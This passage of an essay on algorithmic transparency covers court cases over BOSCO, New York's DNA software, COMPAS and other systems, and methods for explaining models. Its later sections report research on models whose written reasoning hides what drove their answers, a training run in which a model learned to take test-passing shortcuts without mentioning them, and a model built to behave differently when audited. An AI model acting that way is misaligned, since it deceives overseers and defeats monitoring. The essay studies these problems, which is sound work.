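On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests that checked the program against that specification, the source code, and any other document that explained how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal. Civio then complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews such refusals. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property.

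The ministry gave Civio a "functional analysis", which described what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which listed situations an applicant might be in and how the algorithm would respond to each. Documents like these can reveal that officials misunderstood the regulations, because the misunderstanding would appear in the specification. They are much less likely to reveal that a programmer misread the specification, unless somebody tested that case and recorded the failure.

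### Two courts refuse

Civio went to court for the code, but a judge in Madrid ruled against it in December 2021. The judge thought that the two documents were enough to show how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, and dismissed the reported faults as unfounded. The judge added that if BOSCO lacked the data to reach a result, officials asked the applicant for documents, so nobody lost the discount that way. But the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes requires the supplier to reject such an application and pass on the reason.

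The government's better argument, which both lower courts accepted, was that the regulations, not the software, determine whether a refusal is lawful. Applicants who disagree with the result can show that they meet the conditions without proving that the program malfunctioned. This is true for someone who knows the rules and is willing to appeal. But it doesn't help people who assume the red flag is correct, and a series of successful appeals would not necessarily lead anyone to correct the program.

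The National Court upheld the refusal in April 2024. It relied on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO, who warned that attackers could study the code for an undiscovered flaw and might then reach records of applicants' disabilities or of gender violence. The report also claimed that attackers could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which Civio recounts with some disbelief in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). The judges noted that Civio had not disproved the risk, though it could have submitted its own technical evidence.

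Meanwhile the Council had changed its mind. In 2024 it decided in favour of access to public algorithms in other cases, and it withdrew from this one when Civio appealed to the Supreme Court. According to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), the court agreed to decide whether it was appropriate to release the code of the program that determines who is eligible.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

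The Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. It concluded that BOSCO makes the decision, although the government had called the program an auxiliary tool, because suppliers enter the data and follow the flag it returns, and no official considers the application. Spanish law requires public bodies to give reasons for certain decisions, including automated ones, and in the court's view the reasons for a BOSCO decision lie in the parameters its designers put into the code.

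In this case, explaining a result is unusually close to justifying it. The regulations set the standard, so anyone who compares them with the code can describe how the program reaches a result and judge whether that result is lawful. A reader of the lender's formula could only describe how it reaches a result, because no law specifies how much a missed payment should count.

The judges also noted that an automated system repeats a mistake in every similar case, which they called a multiplier effect, whereas an official who misreads a form harms one applicant. BOSCO gives no reasons for its decisions, which makes mistakes harder to notice and complaints harder to write. The court observed that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly, so apart from legal action the public depended on access to the algorithm or the code. A "mere functional explanation" from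 the ministry was not enough, because nobody could use it to check the program's instructions exactly and in detail.

The court agreed with the government that copyright protected BOSCO, which Civio had conceded at the hearing, but it gave the copyright little weight. Copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their costs, and the state had written this program because the law required it, not to sell it. The judges suggested ways to reduce the remaining risk, such as a ban on passing the code on, a signed promise to use it only for a limited purpose, or a duty of confidentiality, but they did not make any of these a condition of the order.

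The security argument failed because it was too general. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had stated that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The court accepted this but replied that if it were enough to justify refusal, nobody could obtain any public program's code. The code contained no personal data, and the damage an attacker could do was limited to one narrow procedure. The judges added that outside readers can also find weaknesses early enough for the owner to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

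This last part of the reasoning is not entirely convincing. BOSCO connects to tax and social security databases, so an intrusion might affect more than the electricity discount. The lower courts had heard evidence of that danger, while the court admitted that the benefit of outside scrutiny was only potential. The case for giving the code to one organisation under a duty of confidentiality is stronger than the case for putting it online.

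The ruling is also narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Civio writes in *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* that any public algorithm that affects people's rights must be transparent. The court did require transparency for automated decisions, especially about social rights, but held only that this may "on occasion" require access to source code. A Spanish agency could still argue that its system can be made transparent enough without such access.

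### After the judgment

It is unclear whether the ministry has handed over the code. In August 2026, eleven months after the ruling, Civio's case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, included the functional analysis, the test cases and the court papers, but no code and no findings from it. According to the page, access would let Civio determine whether there were further errors. The known faults in BOSCO are therefore still those that Civio found without the code.

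For now, the case matters mainly as a precedent, and not all public bodies accept that it applies to them. Civio also asked for the model of an AI system that the regional government of Galicia uses to match unemployed people with job offers. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the government and the regional transparency commission refused, arguing that publication would make Galicia lose the return on its investment and create unspecified security problems. Civio has taken the matter to Galicia's high court. Because that dispute is about a model, it may show how far reasoning about hand-written rules extends to systems that learn their rules from data.

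### The step missing from New York's DNA program

In Spain, the right to the code came years after the complaints. In New York City, by contrast, reading the code revealed the fault in the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that the city's medical examiner developed for criminal cases.

FST interpreted samples that contained DNA from more than one person. It computed a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(sample | the suspect contributed) / P(sample | an unknown person contributed instead)

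A ratio of 200 means that the sample is 200 times more probable if the suspect contributed to it than if they did not. The program calculated a ratio for each of several locations in the genome and multiplied them. Suppose three locations give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1. The product is 20, because the third ratio is evidence against the suspect's involvement. If the program leaves that location out, the product rises to 200.

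The laboratory refused for years to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to give a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, access under a protective order that kept the code secret. Adams found a function that dropped locations from the calculation under certain conditions, a step the laboratory had not disclosed. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, later measured its effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function operated in 104 of 439 samples, and it shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. By then the city had used FST in more than 1,300 cases.

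The documents did not mention this step, and the output would not have revealed it either, because a jury that hears "200" cannot tell that the answer should have been 20. An outsider with a correct version of the method could have run both versions and noticed a difference, but would still have needed the code to find the cause.

In October 2017, Caproni lifted the protective order at the request of ProPublica, a news organisation, which then published the code. Adams had needed only confidential access to find the function, but publication allowed other researchers to examine how much it mattered. The laboratory had already begun to replace FST with another program, so the review cannot be credited with ending its use.

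### A right to inspect in New Jersey

The discovery helped defendants elsewhere. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program that also interprets mixed DNA. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treated the code as a trade secret and argued that published validation studies were a better guide to the program's reliability. The company also argued that the code was too long for reading it to be useful, estimating that the roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

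In February 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code and related documents under a protective order, so that defence experts could challenge the program's reliability before trial. The judges pointed to faults that independent reviewers had found in FST and in a third DNA program, STRmix. Validation studies are strong evidence that a program usually gives sensible answers on the kinds of sample tested, but weaker evidence about an unusual sample or an undisclosed step like the one in FST.

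The court decided that the defence could examine TrueAllele's source code. It did not find anything wrong with the program, so the decision is a procedural gain for defendants, not evidence of a fault. The company's estimate of how long a review would take assumed that someone would read every line by hand, which is no longer the only way to review code.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people in a state programme received. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers in an assessment and gave each group a number of hours. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the journalist Colin Lecher (2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and whose assessor could not tell her why.

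Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes, sued the state. Its lawyers obtained the rules through the lawsuit, applied them to clients' assessments, and questioned the people responsible for the system under oath. They learned that the software did not account for diabetes-related problems. Officials also acknowledged that it had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people.

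These were errors in translating fixed rules into software, the type that code review should be good at catching. But the lawyers also had the designers' rules to compare with the results, clients who could describe their needs, and witnesses who had to answer their questions. Someone who had the code but didn't know the rules might have seen nothing odd in how the program handled diabetes.

In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the agency had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. The software's mistakes helped to show why public notice mattered, but the state would have broken the notice rule even if the software had contained none.

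### Rotterdam's trained model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The system gave each person a risk score based on 315 inputs, such as age, sex, family situation and command of Dutch. The city had trained it on records of past investigations.

For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED requested material about the system under freedom of information law and obtained its code, the file containing the trained model, and its training data. With the model file, they could calculate scores for invented people and change one characteristic at a time. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

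The code showed how the city prepared its data. For example, the model could receive a record that a caseworker had written a comment, without any indication of whether the comment was positive or negative. But the code did not contain the relationship the model had learned between sex and risk, just as the lender's six lines do not contain the weight on missed payments. The journalists needed the model itself to find that relationship. With enough scores for real people, they might have found the same pattern from outputs alone, although it would have been harder to separate the effect of sex from other differences between the people.

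Rotterdam had already suspended the system in 2021, after the city's own audit office criticised it. The investigation therefore came too late to spare anyone an inspection, but it gave the public a far more exact account of how the model treated people.

### Where the code made a difference

FST is the only one of these five systems where it is clear that reading the code exposed the fault. The function at fault was hand-written and missing from the documents, and people who saw only the results had little chance of noticing it. Complaints revealed the known faults in BOSCO, the lawyers in the Arkansas case relied heavily on rules and testimony, and the findings about sex and language in Rotterdam required the trained model. In *Pickett*, the defence won the right to inspect the code, but the court had not been given any findings from it.

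This suggests that code review is most useful when people wrote the rule by hand and there is reason to doubt that the documents describe it fully. The evidence is limited, because four of the five systems are based on hand-written rules or methods and only Rotterdam's is not. The lender's system gives a stronger reason to expect code review to be less useful when rules are not written by hand, because its weights are stored outside its code.

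Even where code was important, it was never enough on its own. Adams could recognise the dropped locations as a fault because he knew how the laboratory had said the program worked. In Spain and Arkansas, reviewers could check the code against written rules. Reviewers also needed someone with the power to compel an answer. Spain's ministry ignored Civio's first request, and New York's laboratory kept defence experts out until a judge intervened. In Bovens's terms, the courts added a duty to answer and the possibility of consequences to the information the code provided.

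These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often code review works. Disputes reach court when someone suspects a fault, has a lawyer and has been refused the code. If an agency hands over its code without argument, there is no court judgment, and a reviewer who finds nothing seldom makes the news. Protective orders may hide some findings. The bias also runs in the other direction, because when a court denies access, as two courts did to Civio, any fault that only the code would reveal stays undiscovered.

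## Can a system be explained by its inputs and outputs?

Civio found two faults in BOSCO by comparing what applicants had told the program with the answers they got, without reading any of its code. The American law professor Anupam Chander thinks critics of algorithms should work this way more often. In *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017), a review of Pasquale's *The Black Box Society*, he shares many of Pasquale's worries but argues that the image of a black box wrongly leads people to focus on the algorithm's design. He asks instead for "a transparency of inputs and results".

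### What results can reveal

Chander doubts that programmers often write discrimination into code. They would have to spell it out step by step, document it and get it past colleagues, any of whom could leak it. Prejudice is more likely to enter through the data. Suppose a college uses an algorithm to pick the students who will do best in the job market. If employers favour white applicants, the algorithm can learn to select students from certain postcodes and high schools, which stand in for race, even though its code contains no racist instruction.

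Publishing that code might even help the college defend itself. Chander lists this among six limits of publishing an algorithm. Kroll and colleagues also raise several of the others, such as gaming and complexity, but Chander adds that publication may reveal trade secrets and does not help people who have no choice about using the algorithm.

His model for a better approach is an experiment on human recruiters. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under different names. Names that sounded white, such as Emily, brought 50% more callbacks than names that sounded African American, such as Lakisha. The experiment revealed this difference even though nobody could observe the recruiters' reasoning.

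An auditor could test the lender in the same way, by comparing how often it refuses men and women with similar finances. The auditor would need to know each applicant's sex, although the formula does not use it. Chander thinks organisations have to take race and sex into account to find out whether their systems treat groups differently, and he criticises a Californian proposal that would have stopped the state from collecting racial data.

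Chander makes an exception for government decisions that must respect due process. If an algorithm is a crucial part of such a decision, he would let individuals review it, so his argument does not count against Civio's lawsuit. His argument is also mainly about discrimination, which leaves a pattern in the results. But when New York's DNA program dropped evidence, a jury could not have noticed from the results, because nobody in the courtroom knew the correct answer.

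### The smallest change that gets the loan

A pattern across thousands of applicants is little help to the one whom the lender has just refused. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose telling that person what would have had to be different in the input for the output to change. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest change that works:

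x′ = the input that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x stands for the applicant's real facts, f for the system, y′ for the result the applicant wanted, and d for a measure of how far two sets of facts are apart. To find x′, a computer looks for the input that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the output gets further from the target, and the second grows as the invented applicant gets further from the real one. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to the target.

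The lender's applicant has an income of 30 thousand, one year at the address and two missed payments, which gives z = −0.9. The lender grants a loan when z is at least 0. To measure distance, suppose 10 thousand of income, three years at an address and one missed payment count as steps of equal size.

| Changed facts | z | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 48 | 0 | Granted | 1.8 |
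| 5.5 years at the address | 0 | Granted | 1.5 |
| No missed payments | 0.7 | Granted | 2.0 |
| One missed payment | −0.1 | Refused | 1.0 |
| One missed payment and income of 32 | 0 | Granted | 1.2 |

Giving "two missed payments" as the reason for the refusal would be accurate, but the applicant might conclude that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. They would also have needed to earn a little more.

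The nearest successful change in the table is the last one, but only because of how the lender measures distance. If it counted 20 thousand of income as one step, the income of 48 thousand would be 0.9 steps away and would become the nearest. *Counterfactual Explanations* suggests dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a fact typically varies from person to person. That would not work for this lender if more than half of its applicants had no missed payments, because the deviation for missed payments would be zero and the lender can't divide by zero.

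Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. They then looked for changes to these facts that would have given each student an average prediction. The results depended heavily on how they measured the distance between the real and changed facts. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. Under the first measure, the student would have received an average prediction if white, with a grade average of 5.3, which is well outside the usual range, and a test score of 28.9. After they adjusted the measure for how widely each fact varied, the answer was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and a test score of 33.4.

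The network had 941 weights, which would mean nothing to most students, while each counterfactual needed only three facts. The method's main attraction is that it tells people something they can use while revealing little about the model. The EU's Court of Justice suggested in 2025 that a statement of this kind might be enough to explain a credit assessment. The organisation that produces the statement still needs access to the model. The search for counterfactuals is fast largely because it can calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input.

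The experiment also revealed bias, since the network predicted better grades for black students if their race changed. But *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a counterfactual in which race stays the same does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend looking for systematic bias with large-scale statistics rather than explanations of single decisions, which is close to Chander's position.

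### Assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan argue that this kind of explanation is useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

One assumption is that a change in the input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the applicant raises their income to 48 by taking a job in another town. Their time at the address drops from one year to zero, so z is −0.2 and the lender refuses them again. Another assumption is that data about other applicants show how hard each change is. Incomes may vary widely across the population, but someone who looks after a sick parent may be unable to earn any more.

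The advice also doesn't account for the rest of the applicant's life. Staying at one address for another four and a half years would satisfy the lender, but might mean turning down a better job. The advice also holds only if the system stays the same. If the applicant takes a year to reach the advised income of 48 and the lender has meanwhile raised its cut-off to 0.6, z is 0.2 and p is about 0.55, so the lender still refuses the loan.

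Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also worry about the power this gives to lenders. Every successful change in the table provides a true explanation, so a lender that doesn't want to discuss its rule about addresses can mention income instead. To give advice that suits the applicant, the lender would have to learn more about their life or decide for them what they can change, so a method meant to respect people's autonomy may lead to more intrusion.

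Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. The objections are weaker when an applicant wants to contest a decision. An applicant who is told "With no missed payments you would have got the loan" can't change past payments, but can use the explanation to challenge the decision if the lender has recorded another person's missed payments in their file.

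### Dividing the score among the inputs

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs and gives each a share of the credit or blame. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In its simplest form, the method works like this:

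1. Choose someone to compare the applicant with, such as an average applicant.
2. Starting from that person's facts, replace them one at a time with the real applicant's facts, and note how much the output changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the facts.
4. Each fact's share is the average change it caused.

In the lender's formula each fact changes z by the same amount whatever the order, so the calculation is short:

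share = weight × (applicant's value − comparison value)

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40, five years at their address and 0.5 missed payments, which gives z = 1.6. The refused applicant scored 2.5 lower. The second column divides up that difference, and the third compares the applicant only with people who have the same income and time at their address.

| Input | Against the average applicant | Against people with the same income and years at the address |
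|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 0 |
| Years at the address | −0.8 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Total difference in z | −2.5 | −1.2 |

Both columns are correct, but they use different comparisons. In the second, the applicant's short time at their address accounts for about a third of the gap between them and an average applicant. In the third, only the missed payments matter. The formula does not determine which comparison is right, so somebody has to choose, and a lender could choose the easiest to defend.

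The shares also depend on which output the method divides. If the lender divides the decision instead of z, the order of the steps begins to matter. The average applicant gets the loan and the real one does not, so at some point a changed fact turns the grant into a refusal. In four of the six possible orders, that fact is the missed payments. In one it is income, and in one it is the years at the address. The method therefore attributes two-thirds of the refusal to the missed payments and a sixth to each of the other two facts. When the lender divides z, the missed payments' share is just under half.

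Attributions can mislead people who read them as advice. Income accounts for the smallest share of z when the applicant is compared with the average one, yet a large enough rise in income alone would get the applicant the loan. Raising it to the average of 40 would not be enough, because that would add only 0.5 to z and leave it at −0.4.

### When methods disagree

Shapley values are one of many methods. A simpler one multiplies each of the lender's weights by the applicant's own value, which amounts to comparing the applicant with somebody who has no income, no time at the address and no missed payments. It gives income +1.5, years at the address +0.2 and missed payments −1.6. The applicant's income of 30 helps them here, although it counted against them in the comparison with an average applicant.

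This disagreement is common in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared widely used attribution methods and found that they often identified different inputs as the most important. Many of the practitioners they asked used rules of thumb to resolve such conflicts. When methods disagree, a lender that sees their results before choosing one can pick the explanation it prefers.

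In a formula as simple as the lender's, the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of comparison and output. More complicated models add other difficulties. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks it is a bee. If they then hear that it has three wings, they will probably assume it lost one, but if it has two, they may decide it is a fly. So the importance of the wings depends on how many change. To believe the creature is a spider, they would need to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. A single number for legs and another for wings can't express these dependencies.

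Many attribution methods work by fitting a simple formula to the complicated model near one case. Mittelstadt observes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often call the formula itself an explanation, although it is a tool for deriving explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these formulas to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know where it stops being accurate. A loan applicant usually doesn't know where the approximation fails. Attributions are much more useful to developers, who can test the model further.

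### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness measure

Group audits avoid these problems because they count results instead of explaining single cases. The most influential audit examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives scores from 1 to 10, based on criminal records and answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire does not ask about race, and its maker, Northpointe, kept the program's formula secret.

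For their 2016 study *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They checked which of these people were charged with new crimes over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, then compared the mistakes for black and white defendants.

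| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 5 or more among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share scoring below 5 among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share who reoffended among those scoring 5 or more | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the first row. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be scored as risky. Northpointe replied that the third row was the proper test. A score of 5 or more meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way regardless of the defendant's race. Chander notes that ProPublica's reporters stood by their claim.

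Both sides' figures were compatible, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let r be the share of a group who reoffend, m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and v the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The program correctly flags r × (1 − m) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − v)/v people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone who does not reoffend gives the rate in the first row:

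false positive rate = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m)

Suppose that v = 60% and m = 35% for both groups. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Putting those values of r into the formula gives false positive rates of about 45% and 28%. A program can't equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

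Results alone cannot settle which measure should count. A judge looking at a score will want to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance that the program marks them as dangerous anyway. Choosing between these concerns requires justification, even when everyone agrees on the numbers.

The numbers also depend on which outcome the auditors counted. ProPublica recorded new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, more of the crimes there will lead to charges, and the difference in r will partly reflect policing. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein also found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this changes the third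 row of the table but has little effect on the first two.

A more serious dispute is over what caused the gap. ProPublica also ran a statistical analysis that tried to separate race from age, criminal record and other factors, and concluded that race still made a difference to the scores. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disagreed in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), because ProPublica had assumed that the score changed with age in a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker partly reconstructed COMPAS from its outputs and found that the relationship was probably curved, and that once they allowed for this, the score did not necessarily depend on race. Their criticism does not affect the error rates in the table, which are counts. But they argue that nobody would have needed to guess about age if Northpointe had published the formula, which is an argument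 against relying on results alone.

The COMPAS case therefore supports part of Chander's view. ProPublica found a serious disparity without Northpointe's cooperation, and the company had to respond in public. But Chander asks whether a group gets worse results "given their relevant characteristics", and it's hard to adjust for those characteristics without knowing how the system uses them.

### How much access an auditor needs

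ProPublica had records of real decisions but could not test the system on invented defendants. Auditors who can submit their own inputs have black-box access in the usual sense. Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish this from two other kinds of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

| Access | What the lender's auditor would get |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The chance to submit invented applicants and see the results |
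| White-box | The four weights and every step of the calculation |
| Outside-the-box | Records of past loans, documents, internal test results and staff to question |

For a system as small as the lender's, black-box access can be almost as good as white-box access. If the system returns p, an auditor who knows the general form of the formula can find the weights with only four invented applicants. An applicant with zero for every fact gives z = −1.0. Adding one thousand of income, one year at the address or one missed payment gives −0.95, −0.8 or −1.8 respectively, and the differences from −1.0 are the weights. If the system returns only "granted" or "refused", the auditor needs many more attempts and can learn only how large the weights are relative to each other.

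Explaining a system by its inputs and outputs stops working as systems grow. Nobody can try every input to a language model, so a tester finds mostly the failures they think to look for. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors with white-box access can search for failures much more efficiently, because they can calculate which changes to an input make the output more harmful. These auditors can also retrain a copy of the model to find out what it can do. Outside-the-box access, such as being able to question staff, helps auditors decide what to test. For example, a tester who submits invented applicants to a lender's system will never discover its blacklist, because invented people are not on it, but a member of staff might reveal it if asked.

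A dishonest organisation can also make a system behave well under examination. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular attribution methods that test a model with many slightly altered inputs, which often describe unlikely people. The researchers built a model that used race to judge real cases but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The methods then attributed the model's decisions to the harmless factors.

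Black-box audits still have advantages that other kinds lack. They are often cheap, reveal few trade secrets, and may not need the company's permission. They also examine the system as people encounter it, including parts that a study of the model alone would miss. Casper, Ezell and colleagues want auditors to keep using such tests but also to have wider access, with safeguards for confidential material. They think auditors should state what access they had, because a clean result from black-box testing is weaker evidence than one from a fuller examination.

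### Reasons that a language model writes

Unlike COMPAS, a language model can output written reasons for its decisions. A lender could give a model an applicant's file and ask for a decision and a letter explaining it. The letter may be clear and relevant, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what led to the decision. Researchers call written reasons faithful if they match what led to the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought.

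Researchers usually test faithfulness with something like a counterfactual. They change part of the input, check whether the answer changes, and then see whether the written reasons mention what they changed. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer instead.

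Later models that reason at length did better, but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. A lender that used such a model might receive a letter citing income when a note elsewhere in the file had decided the case.

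Training can make written reasons less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well in training without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. In theory, such a penalty could teach a model to stop taking shortcuts or only to stop mentioning them.

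The results suggest that the model mostly learned to stop mentioning shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

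The penalty was probably the cause, because in a similar Google run where it no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them. But reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts had become much weaker evidence that the model had taken none. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

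Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers don't train on it. A Google DeepMind team explains in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that models tend to reason in readable language because they learned from human text. The team has developed a framework for judging when training on the reasoning would endanger its readability. Newer models may also need written reasoning less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, reports that OpenAI's Astra model can do much more without written reasoning than the company's Sol model, and can better control what it writes. The commentary quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

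Tests that alter the input do not depend on whether the model's stated reasons are true. A regulator who suspects that the lender's model favours certain districts can submit the same file with different postcodes and compare the decisions. An applicant who has received a single decision letter can't run this test unless the lender allows it.

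## Does looking inside the trained model give a better explanation?

If a regulator changes the postcode in an applicant's file and gets a different decision, the postcode matters. The test does not show how the model got from the postcode to a refusal, for example whether it treated the postcode as a sign of income or ethnicity. Finding that out requires looking inside the trained model, which can mean several things.

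### Levels within the machine

A shop's till that adds up prices can be explained at three levels, which scientists usually call computational, algorithmic and implementational. The computational level covers what the till computes and why: it produces a total because the shop has to charge for everything in the basket. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementational level covers the hardware, down to the voltages on the wires. Two tills can give the same total by different procedures, and the same procedure can run on different hardware. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, trace this division to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who outlined it in 1982 for the study of the brain.

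In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of how that code runs on particular hardware and data. A system can have one kind of transparency without another. New York's DNA laboratory had described its algorithm, but the code contained a step that the description left out. X's 2025 release lacked the working ranking weights, so readers could see the code but not what happened when X ran it. Creel writes about scientists who need to explain results and catch errors, and she recommends aiming for whichever kind is most useful for the task.

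Now suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large neural network. A network consists of many simple units, called neurons, that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. An engineer can read the code that runs the network and record every number it produces while scoring an applicant. In Creel's terms, the code and the run are both transparent. But the engineer still cannot say what procedure the network used to turn the facts about the applicant into a score, because no programmer wrote that procedure down.

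### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording tested how much a complete record of a system helps someone understand it. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip and built a simulation that covers 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries out an operation such as adding two stored numbers, and saves the result. Jonas and Kording could therefore apply the methods neuroscientists use on brains and compare the findings with what engineers know.

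In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion grossly misleading, because each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, that isn't specific to any game. Another method sorted the transistors into several types by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type.

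More data would not have helped, since the simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes a second. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Similarly, an auditor who switches off one neuron in the lender's network and sees a refusal turn into an approval learns that the decision depended on that neuron, but doesn't yet know what the neuron does.

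Comparing a neural network to a chip is somewhat unfair, because engineers designed the chip in modules, whereas training shaped the network. A method that fails on the chip might therefore work on the network. Still, the chip should be easier to explain in most respects because it is small, orderly and free of randomness.

### Explaining how the network learned

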